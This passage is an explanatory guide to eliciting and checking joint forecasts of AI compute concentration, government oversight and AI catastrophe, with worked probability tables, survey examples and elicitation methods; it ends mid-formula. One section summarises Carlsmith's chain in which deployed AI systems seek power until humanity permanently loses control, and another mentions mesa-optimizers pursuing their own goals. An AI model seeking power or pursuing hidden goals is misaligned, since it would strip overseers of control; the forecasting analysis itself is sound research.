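# Joint forecasts of compute concentration, oversight policy and AI catastrophe: how to elicit them, test their coherence and read linked market prices

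## What does a joint forecast add to separate forecasts?

A joint forecast gives a probability for every combination of answers to a set of questions. People who forecast AI usually take one question at a time, such as how much of the world's computing power a few companies will own in 2030, whether governments will have restricted an AI system, or how likely AI is to cause a disaster. The answers probably depend on one another. A few owners might be easier to regulate than many, or better able to resist regulation, and either would affect the chance of disaster. A joint forecast includes these links, which separate probabilities leave out.

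*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise. As is usual, the 272 experts judged each of the 24 risks separately. Assuming that companies and governments add no new safeguards, the experts gave an average probability of 21.5 percent to catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030, and 18.0 percent to catastrophic harm from the centralization of power. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The average was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks.

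Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote that they did not assess how likely it is that at least one of the eighteen catastrophes occurs, and that the outcomes are likely correlated. Eighteen risks of 10 percent each would give an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe if they were independent, and a 10 percent chance if they always occurred together.

### Three questions and eight combinations

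The example from here on uses three yes-or-no questions. In the first, "compute" means the processing capacity of the chips that train and run AI systems.

- **C** (concentration): at the end of 2030, the five largest owners hold more than 75 percent of the world's AI compute.
- **O** (oversight): by then the US, the UK or the EU has restricted the release of an AI system on safety grounds.
- **X** (catastrophe): in 2031 to 2035, an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or costs at least $100 billion.

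The threshold in C is not far from present conditions. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, though its data miss some of the world's chips. The probabilities in the table are illustrative numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow, not forecasts from a panel.

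| C | O | X | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.098 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.262 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.048 |
| yes | no | no | 0.192 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.027 |
| no | yes | no | 0.113 |
| no | no | yes | 0.032 |
| no | no | no | 0.228 |

Exactly one of the eight rows will turn out to be true, so their probabilities add up to 1. A joint probability is the probability that several events all occur, which Spicker's *Probabilities with More than One Event* describes in set language as the probability of their intersection. The first row is the joint probability of C, O and X, and the whole table is the joint distribution of the three questions.

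The eight rows must sum to 1, so a forecaster who fills in seven has fixed the eighth. Three separate forecasts supply only three numbers, which leaves four open. This shortfall grows quickly with the number of questions. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations, and ten separate forecasts leave 1,013 numbers open.

### Marginal and conditional probability

The probability of one event taken alone is its marginal probability, which is the sum of the probabilities in every row where the event happens. For C, that is 0.098 + 0.262 + 0.048 + 0.192, so P(C) = 0.6. The same method gives P(O) = 0.5 and P(X) = 0.205. Separate forecasts of the three events would give only these three numbers.

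A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the supposition that another occurs. To find the probability of X given O, written P(X|O), discard the four rows in which O fails. The remaining rows total 0.5, and X happens in 0.098 + 0.027 = 0.125 of that. Hence

P(X|O) = P(O and X) / P(O) = 0.125 / 0.5 = 0.25.

If O does not occur, the probability of X is P(X|not O) = 0.080 / 0.5 = 0.16. For concentration, P(X|C) = 0.146 / 0.6 = 0.243 and P(X|not C) = 0.059 / 0.4 = 0.148. P(O|X) is different from P(X|O). It is the chance that a restriction came first given that a catastrophe occurred, which is 0.125 / 0.205, or about 0.61.

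A marginal probability is an average of conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each supposition is, as in 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.205. The Delphi panel's forecast for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 percent to 12 percent in a scenario with pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards. Combining those two figures into one overall forecast requires an estimate of how likely the safeguards are.

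In the table, news of a restriction raises the forecast of catastrophe from 0.205 to 0.25, even though governments would restrict a release to prevent harm. The 0.25 is the probability that a forecaster with these beliefs should give to catastrophe on learning that O has happened. It doesn't show whether the restriction helps. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) built diagrams of AI risk from such probabilities, and they note that the link between an earlier event and a later one may or may not be causal.

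### Independence and correlation

Two events are independent if learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. This is true exactly when the probability of both equals the product of their individual probabilities. For three events to be independent, the product rule has to hold for each pair and for all three together.

Someone who had only the separate forecasts might multiply them to get 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.205 = 0.0615. The joint probability in that row of the table is 0.098, about 1.6 times as high. Natural hazard researchers use the same ratio. *Global hotspots for the occurrence of compound events* calls it the likelihood multiplication factor and finds high values in parts of North America for heavy rain and hail, which the same severe storms can bring.

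Events that occur together more often than the product of their marginals are positively correlated; if they occur together less often, the correlation is negative. All three pairs in the table are positively correlated. O and X, for example, have a joint probability of 0.125 against a product of 0.1025. Statisticians often rescale that difference so that it lies between −1 and 1:

[P(O and X) − P(O)P(X)] / √[P(O)(1 − P(O)) P(X)(1 − P(X))] = 0.0225 / 0.202 ≈ 0.11.

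This correlation is weak, and the one between C and O, at about 0.24, is only moderately stronger. Weak correlations still add up across several questions. They also raise the probability that none of the events happens, which is 0.228 in the last row, whereas multiplying the separate probabilities would give 0.159.

Separate forecasts can each be correct and still miss how the events depend on each other. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example in which a hidden fair coin is flipped first. Every later toss has a 2/3 chance of heads if the hidden coin landed heads, and a 1/3 chance if it landed tails. Anyone who cannot see the hidden coin is right to forecast 1/2 for each toss. Yet the chance of ten heads in a row is almost nine times what it would be with ten independent fair coins. In a forecasting contest with a long series of tosses, someone who always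 says 1/2 should also expect to finish behind whoever happened to bet on the correct side of the hidden coin.

On the morning of the 2016 US presidential election, the website FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 23.0 percent chance of winning Pennsylvania and a 16.5 percent chance of winning Wisconsin. Multiplying these, as if the states were independent, gives a 3.8 percent chance of winning both. But in *Epic Fail?*, an article in the statistics magazine *Chance*, Arnold Barnett of MIT pointed out that the two states had voted for the same candidate in 10 of the previous 12 elections. He took 10/12 as the probability that they would agree again, kept FiveThirtyEight's probability for each state, and calculated the probability of each of the four possible combinations of results. Trump's chance of winning both states came to 11.4 percent, three times the product. When Barnett added Michigan,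 at 21.1 percent, the chance of winning all three was about 1 in 9, compared with 1 in 125 from multiplication.

Correlation lowered Trump's chance of winning at least one of the three states, which was all he needed because he had won 260 electoral votes elsewhere. That chance would have been 49 percent if the states were independent, but Barnett put it at about a third. A forecaster who ignores a positive correlation therefore underestimates the chance of winning all three states and overestimates the chance of winning at least one. Barnett's numbers are rough, as he says, because twelve elections are little evidence for the 10/12 figure, but the direction of both errors does not depend on its exact value.

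Forecasters can make the same mistake when they add new evidence. The statistician Andrew Gelman had helped update a forecast of that election using early-voting tallies. The model allowed for correlated errors between states in the polls but not in the early-voting estimates. Gelman (2016) blamed this omission for probabilities that were wrongly close to 100 percent.

### The range that two marginals allow

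Multiplying is a guess about how events are related. Without any such guess, the marginals of two events A and B still confine their overlap to a range:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

The upper limit holds because two events cannot occur together more often than the rarer one occurs. The lower limit is above 0 only when the marginals add up to more than 1, because the events must then overlap. C and O have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, so P(C and O) must be between 0.1 and 0.5. The probabilities of O and X add up to only 0.705, so P(O and X) could be anywhere from 0 to 0.205.

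A forecaster who reports only P(O) = 0.5 and P(X) = 0.205 might believe either end of that range. If the joint probability is 0.205, catastrophe happens only after a government has restricted a release, so P(X|O) is 0.41 and P(X|not O) is zero. If the joint probability is 0, catastrophe happens only where no government has restricted a release, and the two conditional probabilities are swapped.

Applying the rule to the Delphi averages gives a chance of between 0 and 18.0 percent that dangerous capabilities and power centralization both lead to catastrophe, and between 21.5 and 39.5 percent that at least one does. Combining the averages this way is not strictly justified, because experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the two averages come from different sets of people.

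Pairwise forecasts narrow the possible joint distributions considerably but do not determine a single one. In the example, even if a forecaster gives all three marginals and all three pairwise overlaps, the probability of C, O and X together could be anything from 0.066 to 0.125. Below 0.066, the probability of X occurring without C or O would be negative, and above 0.125, all three events would occur together more often than O and X do.

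### Who needs the joint numbers

One use of a joint forecast is to help planners who have to prepare for combinations of outcomes. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of futures that the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote for testing policies, developed from an earlier set built from such combinations. For the earlier set, GO-Science and more than 70 experts picked five uncertainties, including access to AI, safety and geopolitics, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They removed those they found implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and the experts then voted for the five most diverse and informative.

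GO-Science leaves the likelihood of each scenario out of scope, on the ground that calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty. This concern has some merit, because an unsupported probability can mislead. But ruling out 19 combinations as implausible or incoherent is already a crude joint forecast, which gives those 19 a probability near zero and leaves the other 13 without one. An official with a fixed budget would want to know more about those 13. In the running example, nearly half of the total probability of catastrophe is in the single row where ownership is concentrated and a government has already restricted a release. An emergency plan that assumed a lightly regulated industry would miss that row, and the planner could not discover this from the three marginals.

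Insurers and development agencies also need joint probabilities, for floods and droughts, and have better means of estimating them. *Advancing research on compound weather and climate events via large ensemble model simulations* used 3,100 years of simulated climate to estimate how often hot and dry seasons coincide, and found that a sample of that size was essential for a robust answer. No comparable data exist for C, O and X, so their joint probabilities have to come from judgement.

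The other user is a researcher trying to find out why two people disagree. Suppose Ana holds the beliefs in the table, with P(X) = 0.205, while Ben and Dana both put P(X) at 0.169, for different reasons. Ben accepts Ana's conditional probabilities, 0.25 and 0.16, but thinks a restriction has only a 0.1 chance of happening. Dana agrees with Ana that the chance is 0.5, but puts P(X|O) at 0.178 instead of 0.25. If a government does restrict a release, Ben moves to 0.25 and agrees with Ana, while Dana moves only to 0.178 and ends up further from Ana than before. McCaslin and colleagues looked for such differences by interviewing 24 experts and skilled forecasters and asking them which events would substantially shift their forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100.

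## How should the three questions be worded so that their answers can be combined?

Ana and Ben gave a restriction chances of 0.5 and 0.1, but they may agree about what governments will do and have read question O differently. If Ben counts only binding orders and Ana also counts a request that a company grants, they have answered different questions, and comparing their joint distributions will not show where they disagree.

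Wording can also make two events correlated partly by definition. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's Delphi study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, includes intangible harms such as the collapse of democratic norms in catastrophic harm, along with deaths and financial losses. If X included that collapse, a few companies' control of AI could count towards both C and X.

Wording can also remove the dependence between answers. An event that is certain is independent of every other event, because learning that it happened doesn't change any other probability. If O covered only whether some authority has the legal power to restrict a model, it would already be certain, because the answer has been yes in the EU since August 2026. P(X|O) would then equal P(X) for everyone.

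### Compute: owners or users

The 71 percent share of the five largest companies is based on the hardware they own. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company that provides them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives separate estimates of the compute that five leading developers use. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

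| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

These central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 31 percent of the roughly 20 million that manufacturers had sold by then. This share can be compared with the owners' 71 percent because the ownership data also count chips sold. But chips take weeks or months to install. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. The five developers used 38 percent of the first total or 51 percent of the second.

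The choice of measure depends on how the forecaster thinks compute leads to harm. Ownership is a suitable measure for someone who worries that a few companies will become too powerful to regulate, or who hopes that governments can supervise AI through the few companies able to cut off a customer's chips. The amount of compute each developer can use is more suitable for someone who fears that one developer will train a dangerous system far ahead of its rivals, or cut corners in a race with them. A forecaster concerned with rivalry between states needs shares by country. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute is in the United States.

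Ownership and use of compute can also change separately. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which raises Anthropic's share of use but does not change who owns the compute. Use may concentrate faster than ownership. In what Epoch AI calls a naïve illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute, grow a third faster than the total, and would be using about 80 percent within five years. The running example tracks ownership mainly because the data are firmer; Epoch AI describes its estimates of developers' compute as more tentative than its usual work.

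Even for owners, the share depends on the unit. An H100-equivalent reflects a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI also has an index of how many requests a chip can serve at once when running AI agents, which also depends on memory and the links between chips. The world's total compute grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 on the 8-bit measure and 4.6-fold on the index, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up 50 percent of the total on the 8-bit measure and about 73 percent on the index, so a company that had bought mostly Blackwells would own a larger share of the world's compute on the index.

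### Oversight: a law, a power, a restriction or obedience

Governments can pass a law, hold a power that they may or may not use, restrict a particular release, or get companies to do as they ask. Any of these can happen without the others, as four events in 2026 showed.

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The section on this framework states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

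Ten days later the government used export controls, a power it already had, to bar every foreign national from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban extended to the company's foreign employees, and Anthropic had to switch off both models for all customers to comply. The government lifted the controls about two weeks later, as Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

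Later in June the administration asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before release, in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and began with about 20 companies, according to Axios's *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

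The European Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act took effect on 2 August. It can now fine a developer up to 3 percent of its global turnover, or require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), the Commission says it prefers technical dialogue with companies and turns to these powers where dialogue is not enough.

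| Event in 2026 | New law | Binding power | First release restricted | Company complied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US executive order, 2 June | no | none created | no | nothing to obey |
| US export-control directive, 12 June | no | yes, and used | no, the models were already out | yes |
| US request about GPT-5.6, June | no | not used | yes, by agreement | yes |
| EU enforcement powers, 2 August | no, the AI Act is older | yes, available | not by itself | not by itself |

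Question O comes from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), for which the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and people with strong forecasting records when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the *initial* public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The survey closed on 10 June, two days before the directive. The institute ruled that the directive did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. It said it would watch the events around GPT-5.6 to see whether they counted.

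The distinction behind that ruling matters for X, though it may seem pedantic given that the government had just forced a company to withdraw a product with hundreds of millions of users. A restriction before release can keep a dangerous model from the public, whereas a recall comes after people have had the chance to misuse it, so a forecaster could reasonably expect the two to affect the risk of catastrophe differently.

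It is harder to decide whether to count requests. The liberal Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), both argue that the voluntary American scheme works as a compulsory one. If they are right, a question about binding orders could resolve "no" in a country where officials clear every important model. But counting requests is also a problem, because officials and companies can keep them private, and then nobody outside knows whether one occurred. It is better to reserve O for binding acts and ask about requests separately, although this makes the table larger.

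The definition of a binding act should include agreements. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a company in dialogue with the Commission can offer commitments, and that the Commission may make them legally binding and take no further action. A developer whose commitment to delay a model was made binding would be under effective oversight without ever receiving an order.

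### Catastrophe: fifty deaths or a tenth of humanity

The Forecasting Research Institute used two thresholds in the same survey. The lower one, which X reuses, is 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage from an AI-driven event. The higher one is an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. That is over 800 million deaths, about 16 million times the 50 deaths in the lower threshold.

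Oversight might affect these two outcomes differently. For the smaller event, forecasters thought most often of AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems, then transport accidents and deliberate weaponization. Restricting a release might stop a new model from helping someone design a pathogen, but it would do little about faulty software already running in a power grid. Small disasters may even make large ones less likely, since some forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. An estimate of P(X|O) at the lower threshold therefore can't be used as an estimate at the higher one.

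Other definitions fall between the two. The Delphi study used a million deaths, and the forecasting site Metaculus has a question, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, with a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. An attack in which the AI works as the attacker intended counts as "AI-driven" but not as a "malfunction".

The Metaculus question also states its threshold in 2021 dollars, because inflation would otherwise lower the real threshold a little every year. A damage threshold also needs to define what counts as a single event. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, so losses from separate frauds committed with the same AI tool could pass $100 billion in a few years without any single disaster. At the higher threshold, the wording has to exclude ordinary deaths, because nearly 4 percent of the world's population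 dies in any five-year period.

### Rules for linking the questions

X starts in 2031 because C and O end in 2030. Suppose instead that O and X both covered the years up to 2030, that a catastrophe had a 0.1 chance, and that restrictions did nothing to prevent one. Governments restrict a release with probability 0.9 if there has been a catastrophe and 0.4 if there has not. Then

P(O) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45

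P(X|O) = 0.09 / 0.45 = 0.2

P(X|not O) = 0.01 / 0.55 ≈ 0.018.

Catastrophe would look eleven times as likely with oversight as without it, only because catastrophes provoke oversight. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey has a similar overlap. It asked for the chance of a global catastrophe by 2030 if AI progress until then is slow, and if it is rapid. A disaster in 2028 that killed a tenth of humanity would probably slow AI research, making the slow scenario more likely.

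A drawback of separate periods is that X omits any disaster before 2031. Such a disaster could provoke a restriction and also be a sign of more disasters to come, which would correlate O with X even though O comes first. A panel that takes this possibility seriously should also ask about earlier disasters.

Questions that share a subject should share a date and a source. "By 2030" is too vague, because some people will take it to mean the start of the year and others the end. Epoch AI has published the five companies' share of compute as 71 percent in one summary of its ownership data and as about two-thirds in another. Suppose one question is whether the five own more than 70 percent and another is whether everyone else owns more than 30 percent. Judges who consulted different summaries could answer yes to both, even though every careful forecaster had given that combination a probability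 of zero. The wording should therefore name one data series and the day the judges will read it.

No single clause or act should settle two questions. If a government restricted a widely used model in late 2030 and kept the restriction in place, businesses that relied on the model might lose $100 billion in 2031. A loosely worded X would count that loss as an AI-driven catastrophe, so the restriction would satisfy both O and X. An order to break up a large owner of compute should not count toward O either, because it could also decide C.

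Forecasters also need to know what happens if a condition is never met. If no government restricts a release, a forecast of P(X|O) can't be tested, so the judges should cancel the question. In a called-off bet, the bookmaker likewise refunds a bet on one event unless a second event occurs. If the judges instead marked the question "no", a forecaster who wanted a good score would report the chance that O and X both happen, which is 0.125 in the running example, rather than the 0.25 that the question was meant to elicit. Conditions that nobody can check need a rule too. The Trump administration reportedly finalized its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, so a condition about its contents could be met without the judges knowing.

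The condition also needs its own probability, which serves as the weight in an overall forecast. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how an earlier survey by the same institute's panel failed to ask for this probability. The survey team asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030, rather than how likely rapid AI progress was. Someone sure that 30 percent would choose it should answer 30, even if they thought rapid progress had only a 5 percent chance. The team had wanted a question it could later score. It corrected its description of the question but maintained that the main findings stood.

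Finally, thresholds should leave the answer uncertain. With a threshold of 60 percent, which the five companies had already passed by early 2024, P(C) might be 0.97. If P(X) is 0.205, P(X|C) must then lie between 0.18 and 0.21, whatever the forecaster believes about concentration. P(X|not C) could take any value, but it would describe only unusual scenarios, such as one in which courts had broken up the cloud companies.

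A threshold can also be too high. The panel's median expert put the probability of a global AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1 percent or less in both the slow and the rapid scenario. At that level, people who round to whole percentages cannot record a doubling in risk from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, and the panel will probably never learn who judged the risk best. Yet the death of a tenth of humanity is what many people most want to forecast, so it deserves its own question, with answers in the form "1 in 2,000", alongside a question about an X that has a realistic chance of happening.

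With these choices made, the three questions read as follows:

- **C:** On 31 December 2030, the five companies that own the most AI compute together own more than 75 percent of the world total in H100-equivalents. The judges use the central estimate in Epoch AI's ownership data as it stands on 30 June 2031. Rented chips count for the company that rents them out, and each Chinese company counts separately.
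- **O:** By 31 December 2030, an authority of the US, the UK or the EU has issued an order, or made a company's commitment binding, that delays or limits the first public release of an AI system because of a risk to public safety or national security. Requests, recalls and orders to break up a company do not count.
- **X:** Between 1 January 2031 and 31 December 2035, a single event that would not have happened without the action or failure of an AI system kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage in 2026 dollars. The cost of complying with a government restriction does not count.

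## How can a person's joint distribution be elicited?

With the wording settled, Ana can assign probabilities to the eight combinations of C, O and X. She needs to give only seven, because the eight must sum to 1. In general, n yes-or-no questions require 2ⁿ − 1 probabilities, which is 1,048,575 for twenty questions. Someone who gave one every ten seconds, day and night, would need about four months.

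In their research review *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017) distinguish how many answers a method requires from how hard each one is to give. Asking for fewer numbers requires an assumption about how the events depend on one another, and the people answering may not share it.

### Stating the cells directly

With only eight combinations, Ana can fill in the table herself. An interviewer gives her 1,000 counters and a sheet with eight boxes. She puts 98 in the box for "concentration, restriction and catastrophe", 262 in the box for the first two without a catastrophe, and so on. The interviewer then adds up the boxes and tells her that she has put 205 counters on catastrophe, and that 125 of the 500 she put on restriction are also on catastrophe. If either total surprises her, she moves some counters. Any arrangement of the 1,000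 counters gives a joint distribution, so her probabilities are always consistent with one another.

The stated probabilities can still depend on how the interviewer divided the outcomes into boxes. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, showed that people's stated probabilities are biased towards equal shares for all the events on a list. Catastrophe occurs in four of Ana's eight boxes, so equal shares would give it 0.5. If a fifth of her answer came from this bias and the rest from her beliefs, she would report P(X) as 0.264 instead of 0.205. If the interviewer had merged the four catastrophe boxes into one, leaving five boxes, equal shares would give catastrophe 0.2 and she would report 0.204.

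A variant replaces the boxes with short stories. Ana ranks the eight scenarios from most to least likely, gives the top one a weight of 100 and weights the others relative to it. Weights of 100, 87, 73, 43, 37, 18, 12 and 10 add up to 380, and dividing each by 380 reproduces her table to within about 0.001. The weights are needed because the ranking alone would fit any P(X) from 0 to 0.5.

People may find it easier to compare two scenarios than to assign a probability to one. But added detail can make a scenario more convincing while making it less likely, and the scenarios have to cover every possibility. If officials weighted only the five scenarios that GO-Science selected, they would learn how likely those five are relative to one another, but not how likely it is that none of them happens.

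### Chains, and Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk

Ana can also take the questions one at a time, each on the supposition that the earlier ones came out a certain way:

- P(C) = 0.6
- P(O|C) = 0.6 and P(O|not C) = 0.35
- P(X|C, O) = 0.272, P(X|C, not O) = 0.2, P(X|not C, O) = 0.193 and P(X|not C, not O) = 0.123

Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of a row, as in 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.272 = 0.098. A chain needs seven numbers, just as the cells do, but any seven numbers between 0 and 1 will give a coherent joint distribution. The questions can mathematically come in any order, but calendar order is safer for Ana, because a chain that began with X would ask her for P(O|X), which people easily confuse with P(X|O).

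Working through a chain can change the forecaster's mind. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) gives the example of an expert who first puts an event at 10 percent. The expert then estimates how likely a related event is, and how likely the first event would be with and without it, and arrives at 13 percent. The expert then has to decide which figure to keep. Molly regards the gap as a sign that the related event was worth thinking about.

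The best-known chained estimate of AI risk is in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith split the claim that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability conditional on all the earlier ones being true.

| Premise, in brief | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capable AI systems that plan and pursue goals become feasible to build | 0.65 | 0.65 |
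| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 0.40 | 0.208 |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 0.135 |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.051 |

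The product is about 5 percent, which Carlsmith later raised to about 10 percent. Six yes-or-no questions have 64 combinations of answers, so specifying their joint distribution normally takes 63 numbers. Carlsmith needed only six because he wanted only the probability that all six premises are true.

Critics object that long chains make risks look too small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015, for example, Nate Silver of FiveThirtyEight listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50 percent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 percent. Trump's victory does not by itself refute that forecast. But 50 percent looks too low for the sixth stage, because a candidate who has survived five has already shown that many of the reasons for doubting him were wrong.

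The same could happen with Carlsmith's premises. If companies have deployed unsafe systems that have already done a trillion dollars of damage, human safeguards are probably weaker than they look today, so a forecaster who pictures today's safeguards will give the fifth premise too low a probability. People may also avoid probabilities near 1, and the effect compounds across premises. Six premises at 0.9 each give 53 percent, while six at 0.98 give 89 percent. A chain also omits any catastrophe in which one of its premises is false, such as one caused by carelessly deployed systems that are not especially hard to make safe.

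Multiplying a chain of conditional probabilities gives the exact joint probability if they are all right, however long the chain is. Multiplying Ana's three marginals gave too low a figure for her first row because the second and third should have been conditional probabilities. A direct estimate of the whole scenario is not obviously better, since people tend to overestimate the chance that several things all happen, according to the research that Werner and colleagues reviewed. When 42 people who follow the AI risk debate gave probabilities for steps like Carlsmith's and also an overall estimate, the product of the steps was close to the overall estimate. This is mildly reassuring, although people who answer both in one sitting may make them match.

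The objection is strongest against the later premises and the missing paths, and a forecaster can check both. Raising the third, fourth and fifth premises by ten percentage points each takes Carlsmith's product from 5.1 to 9.3 percent, so a forecaster who doesn't fully suppose that the earlier premises are true could nearly halve the final estimate. A forecaster can also write a chain of everything that has to go right for the world to avoid catastrophe. If long chains always shrink the final number, this one will make safety look too unlikely, and comparing the two results will show how much the estimate depends on the framing.

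### Bayesian networks, and the difficulty of agreeing on one

In a Bayesian network, the forecaster draws an arrow from one event to another if the first bears directly on the probability of the second, then gives each event one probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that point to it. Leaving out arrows reduces the number of probabilities needed. With all three arrows, from C to O, from C to X and from O to X, Ana's network needs 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 probabilities and is the same as her chain.

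If Ana thought concentration affected the risk of catastrophe only through oversight, she could drop the arrow from C to X. She would then need only two numbers for X, 0.25 with a restriction and 0.16 without, and five in all. But this is a strong assumption, and her table contradicts it. Without the arrow, P(X|C) falls from 0.243 to 0.214 and P(X|not C) rises from 0.148 to 0.192. P(X) stays at 0.205, so someone who checked only the marginals would miss that the difference in risk between a concentrated and an unconcentrated world had shrunk by about three-quarters.

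It is hard to elicit a joint distribution over many questions without a network. If no event in a network of twenty has more than three arrows pointing to it, the forecaster has to give at most 143 probabilities instead of more than a million.

When many arrows point to one event, a rule can fill in most of its table. The most common rule, the noisy-OR, assumes that each cause can bring about the effect on its own and that the causes do not interfere with one another. A "leaky" version adds a background chance for causes outside the network. Suppose Ana gives only three of her numbers for X: 0.123 with neither concentration nor a restriction, 0.2 with concentration alone and 0.193 with a restriction alone. The rule then calculates the chance of no catastrophe when both are present as 0.8 × 0.807 / 0.877 = 0.736, so P(X|C, O) is 0.264, close to her own 0.272. With ten causes, she would need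 to give 11 numbers instead of 1,024. The rule would fail for someone who believes that restrictions make concentrated ownership less dangerous, because it cannot represent one event weakening another's effect.

People who want to compare their numbers also have to agree on the events and arrows. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which David Manheim and other researchers began to describe publicly in 2021, ran into this difficulty early. Its members built a large network in which the nodes are disputed claims about AI and the arrows show how the claims bear on one another. The network outputs the likelihood of various kinds of failure. The textbook procedure would be to ask experts whether the structure is right and then collect probabilities for each node.

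The team found that it could not start there because experts did not share the vocabulary. A forecast of when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive is of little use if experts mean different things by it or think the concept is confused. The team's other example was "mesa-optimizer", roughly a trained system that has come to pursue its own goal. Researchers disagree about what counts as one, and people who don't already worry about the problem can hardly answer a question about it, so most answers would come from people who do.

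The researchers therefore went back a step and borrowed pile sorting, a method from anthropology. A participant receives cards with terms from AI safety, arranges them in groups that seem useful, and explains the groups aloud. Participants can add missing terms or copy a card that belongs in two places. When the researchers described the method, they had tried it only on themselves and had not worked out how to summarize the results except by discussing them at length.

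An organizer can avoid this work by imposing a network and asking only narrow questions, on which experts agree more readily, but that agreement may be misleading. If two experts accept every number in a network and still disagree about the overall risk, at least one of them must reject the network. Molly traces such disagreements to the basic concepts people think with. One person may see several questions as tests of a single thing, such as the competence of institutions, while another sees them as unrelated. Molly suggests that each person forecast on the other's diagram and then discuss with the other where and why their answers differ. Ana and Ben could do this with C, O and X. If Ben thinks the speed of AI progress drives all three, he will want a fourth event in the diagram, and Ana won't be able to tell why from her seven numbers.

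### Copulas for quantities

C and X each reduce a quantity to a yes or no. Instead of asking whether the five largest owners will hold more than 75 percent of AI compute, the interviewer could ask Ana for a distribution over their share in 2030, and another over the dollar losses from AI-driven events in 2031 to 2035. A table with one cell for each combination of outcomes no longer works, because each quantity can take too many values.

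A copula is a rule that joins separate distributions into a joint one. Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, explain how to use one with expert judgement. The interviewer first gets Ana's distribution for each quantity, for example by asking for values that she thinks it has a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of staying below. Next, each value is replaced by its percentile in her distribution, so that her median share and her median loss both become 0.5. The copula K gives the joint distribution of the two percentiles:

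P(share ≤ s and loss ≤ l) = K(F(s), G(l)),

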